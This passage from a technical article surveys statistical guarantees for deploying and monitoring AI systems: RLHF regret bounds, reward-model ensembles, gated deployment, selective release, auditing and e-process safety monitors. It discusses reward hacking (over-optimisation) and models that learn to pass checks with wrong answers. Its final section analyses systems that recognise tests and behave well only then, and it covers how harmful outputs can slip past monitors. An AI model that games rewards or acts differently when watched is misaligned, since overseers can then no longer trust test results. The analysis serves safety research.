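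Regularisation in practice is often very weak. Li and Yan cite optimal values of $\beta$ around 0.01 and 0.02 for InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this makes $\eta$ at least 50 and $e^{2\eta}$ more than $10^{43}$, so the bound is too loose to be useful for any feasible amount of training. The squared-error bound also improves on an ordinary bound only when reward errors are smaller than roughly $\beta$. The exponential factor may reflect a real difficulty as well as a weakness of the proof, because Li, Oh and Li cite a result that learners without deliberate exploration can need a number of samples exponential in $1/\beta$.

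### What low regret leaves open

As with LinUCB, low total loss during training doesn't show that a particular policy is good, partly because Wu and colleagues measure loss against the best regularised policy. Suppose the reference policy chooses uniformly among 1,000 answers, one with reward 1 and the rest with reward 0. With $\eta = 1$, the best regularised policy has zero regularised loss even though it gives the good answer only 0.27 per cent of the time. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) needs a separate step to convert the greedy learner's regularised guarantee into an unregularised one.

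A bound on the total loss also allows some bad rounds. If the total over 10,000 rounds is at most 20, the average loss is at most 0.002, but 20 of the policies could each have a loss of 1. Wang and colleagues' proof also bounds the loss in each round $t$, which is at most of order $\eta e^{2\eta}/t$, up to logarithmic factors. This supports deploying a late policy when regularisation is strong.

Neither result gives the developer a lower bound computed from the labels, such as the 0.32 for answer B. The greedy learner doesn't compute a confidence set, although Wu and colleagues' proof relies on one that is valid in every round up to $T$. A developer who wants to deploy a policy only if it beats the current one still has to construct a bound.

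### Ensemble and distributional penalties

In practice, developers often approximate a confidence set with an ensemble, meaning several reward models trained on similar data. They can then use the mean score, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* derives all three rules from one formula:

$$\tilde r = -\tau \ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\tau}\big],$$

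where the average is over the models' scores for one answer. A large $\tau$ gives the mean, and a $\tau$ close to zero gives the minimum. If the scores are normally distributed with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$, the formula becomes $m - s^2/(2\tau)$. The paper suggests setting $\tau$ equal to the KL coefficient $\beta$.

The rules can give very different scores. Suppose four models give an answer a score of 1 and a fifth gives it 0. The mean is 0.8 and the minimum is 0. With $\tau = 0.1$, the full formula gives 0.16, but the mean-minus-variance rule gives −0.2, which is lower than every model's score.

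None of these rules specifies a coverage level. Even if the scores followed a correct normal distribution for the unknown reward, the variance penalty would imply a different confidence level for each answer. With $\tau = 0.02$, it subtracts 2.5 standard deviations when the standard deviation is 0.1, for a one-sided coverage of 99 per cent. When the standard deviation is 0.01, it subtracts a quarter of a standard deviation, and coverage falls to 60 per cent. An ensemble of five also estimates the variance poorly, with a relative error of about 71 per cent.

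If five models' errors were independent, and each model were equally likely to score an answer too high or too low, the minimum score would be below the truth 97 per cent of the time. But models trained on the same comparisons tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors were identical, the minimum would be below the truth only 50 per cent of the time.

Miao and colleagues use a penalty that looks more like the ellipsoid from linear models. They train the reward model to compress each answer into features that predict preferences, and penalise answers whose features lie far from those of answers that were typical before reinforcement learning. The distance accounts for how much the features normally vary in each direction. They prove that this is equivalent to a pessimistic objective in that feature space. Reading the penalty as a confidence bound would still require a valid radius and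 features that capture the true reward.

### Over-optimisation across rounds

Over-optimisation is another name for reward hacking. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) and other studies measure it with a "gold" reward model, a larger network that stands in for human raters and supplies both the labels and the final evaluation.

Wolf and colleagues used this method to track over-optimisation over four rounds. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters and their policy had 410 million. Each round supplied comparisons for 1,000 prompts, and they repeated most experiments with eight random seeds.

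Iteration greatly reduced over-optimisation. In the first round, the gold score became negative at a KL divergence of about 200 from the starting policy. In the experiments that restarted from the original policy, the fourth-round policies kept positive gold scores even at large divergences. The gap between the learned and gold scores narrowed each round, but most methods improved little after the third, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Average scores also understated the problem, since the full distributions of learned and gold rewards diverged at high KL in every round.

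Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest round or a fixed-size sample from all rounds. It also suits the likelihood-based confidence set, which can pool every round without dividing $\delta$ among the rounds.

Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable choice. When training continued from the previous round's policy instead, the average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Starting between the two policies gave steady improvement, but the runs that had over-optimised most severely did not recover. Better labels in later rounds may therefore not be enough to repair a policy that has already exploited an earlier reward model.

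Wolf and colleagues also tested ensembles of the reward models from successive rounds. With 70 million parameters per model, using the mean score was no better than using the latest model alone. With 160 million, using either the mean or the minimum improved results substantially, and by the fourth round both came close to the results from pooling all the data. This is evidence that ensembles can help, but the researchers did not test whether the minimum was a valid lower bound.

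### Errors that more comparisons do not fix

The Bradley–Terry confidence set accounts for label noise. Two raters can disagree about the same pair, and one rater may choose differently on another day. The model treats these choices as random draws with fixed probabilities, which can be estimated more precisely with more comparisons.

Wrong features are a different problem. Miao and colleagues describe reward models that learn to reward length because longer answers often won in the training data. If the available features can't separate length from helpfulness, every reward function in the set may also reward length. Using the worst case over the set then won't protect against a policy that writes long, empty answers.

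Changing raters cause the same problem as any drifting mean. Suppose 1,000 raters in the first round prefer answer A to answer B 70 per cent of the time, and 1,000 new raters in the second round prefer it 40 per cent of the time. Answer A wins 55 per cent of the pooled comparisons, and a 95 per cent anytime-valid interval runs from about 51 to 59 per cent. A pessimist would conclude that raters prefer A, although most current raters prefer B. Wolf and colleagues' experiments couldn't show this effect, because the same gold model supplied every label.

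No reward function can reproduce cyclic preferences, such as answer A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, each 60 per cent of the time. If each pair is compared equally often, the best-fitting rewards are equal, which wrongly predicts that every pair is tied. More data shrinks the confidence set around this wrong conclusion. The set always contains the best-fitting reward function, so it never becomes empty and the developer gets no warning.

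Wu and colleagues also analyse a more general model that directly estimates the probability of winning for each pair. It replaces the best reward with an equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats on average when the KL penalty applies to both. Their greedy guarantee extends to this case, but the factor in the detailed proof grows to about $\eta^3 e^{9\eta}$.

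## Deciding when to deploy, act or stop

Developers often watch results until they look good enough, then deploy a model, release an answer or end a test. The timing of their decision therefore depends on the data, and a bound that is false at that moment can lead them to deploy a bad policy to users.

### Gated deployment

A pessimist replaces the current policy only when the new policy's lower bound exceeds the current policy's value. That value is also unknown, so it is simplest to bound the difference, the new policy's value minus the current one's. In what Karampatziakis and colleagues call gated deployment, the current policy keeps serving users while the developer uses its log to compute an off-policy confidence sequence for this difference. The developer deploys the new policy if the lower end rises above zero and discards it if the upper end falls below zero.

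The current policy's value is simply the average logged reward, so each round gives the estimate

$$w_tY_t - Y_t = (w_t-1)Y_t,$$

where $w_t$ is the importance weight. Suppose a site shows headline A to one visitor in five and headline B to the rest, and the new policy would always show A. A click on A then counts as +4 and a click on B as −1.

In a test on images of handwritten digits, the new policy's value was about 0.17 higher than the old policy's. The gate, using a 99 per cent confidence sequence, approved the new policy after 657 records. An A/B test, which runs both policies on real users, needed only 440, but it would have given half of those users the new policy even if it had been worse. The gate exposes nobody to the new policy before approving it.

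Suppose a new policy is only as good as the current one and will be approved once the lower bound on the difference between them rises above zero. The estimated difference keeps fluctuating around zero, so with repeated checks an ordinary lower bound is certain to rise above zero eventually, and the policy will be wrongly approved. That approval ends the comparison, so later checks can't correct it as they could if a good policy had been wrongly left waiting. A 95 per cent confidence sequence limits the chance of a wrong approval to 5 per cent over all checks.

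A slightly worse policy might not be approved, because its deficit eventually outweighs the noise, but this can take many records. A deficit of a hundredth of a standard deviation stays below one standard error for the first 10,000 records.

The 5 per cent limit applies to one new policy, so a developer who tries several has to divide $\delta$ among them. The newly approved policy also has to keep exploring, because otherwise the developer can't tell from its log if the old policy was better.

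### Releasing answers while training continues

*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) applies a similar rule to single answers. Its main example is a hospital whose question-answering model keeps training on local cases. The hospital's contract allows at most 5 per cent of released answers to fail an automatic check, for instance for wrong dosages. A separate program measures the model's confidence by how many of five sampled answers agree, and releases an answer only if that confidence is above a threshold.

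The program runs an e-process for each of 15 possible thresholds. Let $\alpha$ be the permitted failure rate. For threshold $q$, the outcome of round $t$ is

$$X_t(q) = \begin{cases} -\alpha & \text{if confidence is above } q \text{ and the answer passes,}\\ 1-\alpha & \text{if confidence is above } q \text{ and the answer fails,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Each round multiplies the gambler's wealth by $1-\lambda_t(q)X_t(q)$, where $\lambda_t(q)$ is the bet the program sets before the check. If answers above the threshold fail at a rate of $\alpha$ or more, the gambler can't expect to profit. The program certifies a threshold when the gambler's wealth for that threshold reaches $2m/\delta$, where $m$ is the number of thresholds. It then uses the most permissive certified threshold, and withholds every answer if it has certified none.

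With $m = 15$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the target is £300. At a 5 per cent limit, a gambler who staked everything on each answer passing would reach it after 112 passes in a row. A gambler using Khosravi and Huo's formula for $\lambda_t(q)$ would bet much less and need about 2,060. They prove that the expected wait scales optimally with $\delta$ and the safety margin, but only up to a constant factor, which could be large.

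Let $R_T$ be the share of released answers that have failed by round $T$, and $N_T$ the number released. Their main theorem says that, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, at every $T$,

$$R_T \le \alpha + \bar\nu_T + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)+\ln\ln N_T}{N_T}}\right)$$

once $N_T$ is large enough for the double logarithm to make sense. The term $\bar\nu_T$ allows for drift in the model. With $\delta = 0.1$, the theorem's probability is only 80 per cent.

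The hospital's contract requires $R_T \le \alpha$ at all times. No method can guarantee this if it releases answers that might fail, because $R_T$ is 100 per cent if the first released answer fails. The theorem doesn't specify its constants, but after 100 releases even Hoeffding's fixed-sample allowance would be 0.11, about twice the hospital's limit.

The theorem assumes that the model and its confidence score are fixed before each check, and that loosening the threshold never lowers the failure rate among released answers. It also assumes that the most permissive safe threshold never becomes stricter over time, because the basic version never withdraws a certificate. Another version restarts at intervals and revokes all certificates, which loses about 100 to 400 rounds each time.

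Khosravi and Huo first tested the method on eight sets of questions in medicine, law, finance, science and mathematics, with six limits for each. They found no violations in 480 simulated streams, but the program withheld every answer in 15 of the 48 settings. On the medical exam questions in MedQA, the model failed 31.5 per cent of the time. With a limit of 20 per cent, the program released 39.4 per cent of answers, of which 11.4 per cent failed. Each stream repeated its questions 30 times, so MedQA's 1,018 questions became 30,540 rounds. The method might certify much less in a real deployment with a few thousand answers.

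Khosravi and Huo also tested five models that were still training, using 10,300 newly generated answers. In 100 replays of these answers they again counted no violations, and for each model the program released at least 52 per cent of answers at the main limit. But in the mathematics run, the failure rate reached 57.7 per cent after the first 500 releases, against a limit of 40 per cent. They did not count this as a violation because they judged it within the theorem's allowance. The replays also shuffled the answers, which mixes early and late versions of the model and makes drift harder to see.

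### Auditing for weak spots

Auditors often choose each test case based on earlier results and stop after 10 to 50 cases. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) study what such an audit can establish. Their auditor looks for a failure mode, which is a group of inputs that makes up at least a minimum share of the total (say, 5 per cent) and on which the system's average score is below a target $q$.

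The first hypothesis is that no failure mode exists. In each round, the auditor picks a group and draws a random case from it. If the hypothesis is true, the case passes with probability at least $q$, whichever group the auditor picked. The auditor can therefore combine all the bets into one e-process without dividing the permitted error among groups. Handpicking cases already known to fail would break this guarantee.

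Suppose the target is 83 per cent and the auditor bets that the chosen group's success rate is 60 per cent. A failure multiplies wealth by $0.40/0.17 = 2.35$, and a success multiplies it by $0.60/0.83 = 0.72$. If the rate really is 60 per cent, wealth grows from £1 to £20 after about 20 cases. Since auditors may need time to find a weak group, the most powerful method in Zhou and colleagues' experiments splits the stake among bets that start in different rounds and adapts the assumed success rate.

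Passing an audit requires a different test, one that tries to reject the hypothesis that the auditor's strategy will find a failure mode within a budget of $m$ cases and stay on it. Zhou and colleagues prove that no anytime-valid test can reject this hypothesis before case $m$ with a probability higher than its permitted false alarm rate. An early pass would be little better than a guess, because the auditor might still find a failure mode in the remaining cases.

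A pass means that this auditor's strategy did not detect a failure mode. It rules out failure modes only if the strategy would eventually find any that exist, and only in the limit of a large budget. In simulations, audits with a sampling plan fixed in advance often passed a deliberately weakened system.

Zhou and colleagues also audited a language model that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The model agreed with human annotators 88 per cent of the time overall, but between 58 and 100 per cent in individual categories. The adaptive auditor was not given the categories, yet it learned to sample most from those with low agreement.

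### Stopping when one answer has a majority

Language models are often more accurate when a program samples many answers and picks the most common one. In *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment*, Singh and Chowdhury (2026) stop sampling once they can certify that the model gives one answer more than half the time. The leading answer can change during sampling, so they run a separate e-process for each distinct answer. The $j$th distinct answer to appear gets a share $1/(j(j+1))$ of the permitted error $\alpha$. These shares never add up to more than $\alpha$, even if new answers keep appearing.

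With $\alpha = 0.1$, the first answer needs a wealth of £20 and the second £60. Their largest bet multiplies wealth by 1.8 for each agreeing answer, so seven identical answers in a row are enough. In general, if the model gives an answer with probability $\theta$, certification takes about

$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{\theta\ln(2\theta)+(1-\theta)\ln(2(1-\theta))}$$

samples when $\alpha$ is small. The denominator is 0.37 for $\theta = 0.9$ but only 0.02 for $\theta = 0.6$, so a narrow majority takes about 18 times as many samples.

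A reward model helps set the bets. If it overrates a bad answer, certification may take longer, but the error guarantee still holds because each bet depends only on earlier samples.

Singh and Chowdhury tested the method on 500 mathematics problems with a small model and a cap of 512 samples per problem. It certified an answer early on 65.2 per cent of problems, and 94.5 per cent of those answers were correct. Across all problems, it averaged 196 samples and was 78.0 per cent accurate, compared with 77.8 per cent for the same scoring rule with all 512 samples.

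The certificate concerns only whether an answer is the model's majority answer, which can still be wrong. About 18 of the 326 certified answers were wrong, and a model that strongly favours a wrong answer gets its certificate quickly. The error limit applies to each problem separately, so $\alpha = 0.1$ would allow up to 50 false certificates in 500 problems on average. The measured rate of false certificates was at most 0.4 per cent.

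### Bounding harm across plausible theories

Bengio and colleagues make a decision before every action. Their system blocks an action if any theory that remains plausible gives it too high a chance of harm. The exact statement uses a countable list of theories, each of which gives probabilities for whole sequences of observations. Let $i^*$ be the true theory, $P(i^*)$ its prior weight, and $I_t^\alpha$ the set of theories that the system keeps after the data $Z_{1:t}$. If $\alpha < \delta P(i^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every time $t$ and every context $x_t$,

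$$P(H_t=1 \mid Z_{1:t}, \tau_{i^*}, x_t) \;\le\; \max_{i\in I_t^\alpha} P(H_t=1 \mid Z_{1:t}, \tau_i, x_t),$$

where $H_t = 1$ means harm and $\tau_i$ is theory $i$. The context can include the proposed action, so the system can compare many actions without dividing $\delta$ among them. The proof needs only the prior-to-posterior ratio bound, which keeps the true theory in the set.

If the observations are independent draws from one distribution, the true theory eventually has the highest posterior weight. The system then only needs to check the theory with the highest product of posterior weight and predicted harm, but the proof gives no bound on how much data this takes. Without independence, the true theory may never have the highest weight, so the system keeps a set of theories.

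Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler bound for dependent data, which divides the highest such product by $\delta P(i^*)$. This bound is often useless because it can exceed 1. Their exploding bandit has 1,024 equally likely theories, so with $\delta = 0.05$ the divisor is about 0.00005. If one theory has a posterior weight of 1 per cent and predicts a 1 per cent chance of harm, the bound on the probability of harm is greater than 2.

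The main bound requires $\alpha$ to be below the same threshold of 0.00005. At larger values, the bound still overestimated harm more often than the theorem guarantees. But when $\alpha$ was large, it usually underestimated harm for actions with a true harm probability of 50 per cent, and the high overall rate of overestimation came from less dangerous actions.

Limiting the risk of each action also does not limit total harm. In the experiment, a run could last up to 25 actions. If each action has a 10 per cent chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 actions is 93 per cent. Keeping that chance below 5 per cent would require a limit of about 0.2 per cent for each action.

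### False approval and delayed approval

All these methods can approve something unsafe or delay approving something safe. An anytime-valid test limits the chance of falsely rejecting its null hypothesis, so it limits false approvals only if the null hypothesis is that the thing being tested is unsafe.

| Decision | False approval | Limit on false approval | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated deployment | Deploying a policy that is no better | $\delta$ over all checks | Longer for small differences or poor overlap |
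| Selective release | Certifying an unsafe threshold | $\delta$, under the stability condition | Grows as the safety margin shrinks |
| Audit | Passing a system with a failure mode | Depends on the auditor's skill | At least the budget $m$ |
| Answer sampling | Certifying an answer without a majority | $\alpha$ per question | Long for narrow majorities |
| Harm bound | Allowing an action above the harm limit | $\delta$ over all actions | May block safe actions forever |

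A program that never approves anything makes no false approvals, so it satisfies every limit in the table. Guarantees about delay therefore require separate results, such as Khosravi and Huo's bound on the expected wait. Karampatziakis and colleagues have no such theorem for the gate, and Bengio and colleagues list over-caution as an open problem.

Monitors that interrupt a model's output often test the opposite hypothesis, that the output is safe. Their guarantee limits false alarms, but a harmful output can still get through. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared e-process monitors with a simple rule that raises an alarm when a safety score falls below a fixed threshold. On mathematics problems, the e-process monitors generally caught more wrong solutions than the more cautious threshold rules, but caught them later. The threshold rules raised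 the alarm about halfway through the solution. One e-process monitor also exceeded its false alarm limit at the 5 and 10 per cent levels, possibly because of errors in the probability distributions it has to estimate from calibration data.

### Missing, late and wrong labels

Late labels cause bias if harm takes longer to show than success. Suppose a developer learns of successes on the same day and of harms a week later. An e-process that uses labels as they arrive would include only successes in the first week. The developer can avoid this by using labels in the order of the original answers, or by counting every unresolved answer as harmful. Even then, a service that releases 1,000 answers a day would release 7,000 before the developer could learn of the first harm from a new problem.

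Missing labels are manageable if answers are chosen for checking at random, with a known probability. Khosravi and Huo weight each label by the inverse of that probability, as in off-policy estimation, and prove that the error guarantee is unchanged. In their simulations, though, checking a tenth of answers instead of all of them raised the average wait for a first certificate from 70 rounds to 705, and the number of streams with violations from 1 in 20 to 6 in 20. The correction doesn't work for voluntary user complaints, because nobody knows how likely each harm is to produce a complaint.

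If the hospital checks only the answers it releases, its certificates remain valid, but it can't certify a more permissive threshold because it has no labels for the additional answers that threshold would release.

Wrong labels are harder to correct. When Khosravi and Huo flipped up to 20 per cent of labels at random, the program stayed within its limit by releasing fewer answers. A check that consistently misses half of all failures would be worse, because a certified failure rate of 5 per cent would mean a true rate of 10 per cent.

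### Changed inputs

The gate's guarantee assumes that past and future users come from the same distribution. If the gate approves a policy based on winter traffic, the policy's lower bound may not hold in summer. Schirmer and colleagues' thresholds similarly assume that the labelled calibration examples resemble the outputs in deployment.

Khosravi and Huo tested 16 settings that combined different limits with changes in the order of questions, such as putting the easy ones first. Their program had no violations in 160 streams, but it released nothing in 9 of the 16 settings. In the live mathematics run, the estimated safe threshold became stricter three times in eight rounds of training, which does not meet the condition for permanent certificates.

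A running average can also hide a sudden change. Suppose 2 per cent of the first 5,000 released answers fail, and then the failure rate jumps to 15 per cent. The overall rate reaches the 5 per cent limit only after another 1,500 answers, of which 225 fail. A developer who cares about current users also needs a bound on the recent failure rate.

### Systems that behave differently when tested

A system that recognises tests may behave well only during them. Suppose it never fails in a share $\rho$ of tests, because it recognises them, and fails in the rest at its deployment rate $h$. Its failure rate in testing is then $(1-\rho)h$. An upper bound $u$ on that rate implies only

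$$h \le \frac{u}{1-\rho}.$$

If $u$ is 0.1 per cent and the system recognises 95 per cent of tests, its failure rate in deployment could be as high as 2 per cent. If it recognises every test, the results set no limit on that rate. More tests make $u$ more precise but don't measure $\rho$, the share of tests the system recognises.

Gated deployment is less exposed to this problem because it evaluates the new policy on real users' inputs. A fixed policy that sees only these inputs can't detect whether its choices will take effect. But the evaluation can only assess actions that appear in the log, so it can't reveal the harm from an action that the current policy never tries.

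Selective release also uses real inputs and checks the answers that users would receive. But training rewards the model for passing the same check, so the model may learn to pass it with wrong answers. Khosravi and Huo limit their guarantee to failures that the check detects.

Bengio and colleagues' argument about tampering with harm records also applies here. Suppose a system is always safe under one theory and safe only during tests under another. Both theories predict the same test results, so testing never changes the ratio of their weights. If these are the only two theories and the second starts with a weight of 1 per cent, a guardrail with $\alpha$ below 0.01 keeps the second theory however many tests the system passes, and blocks any deployed action that is too dangerous under it. Only observations that the theories predict differently, such as reliable records of harm from deployment,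 can distinguish them.
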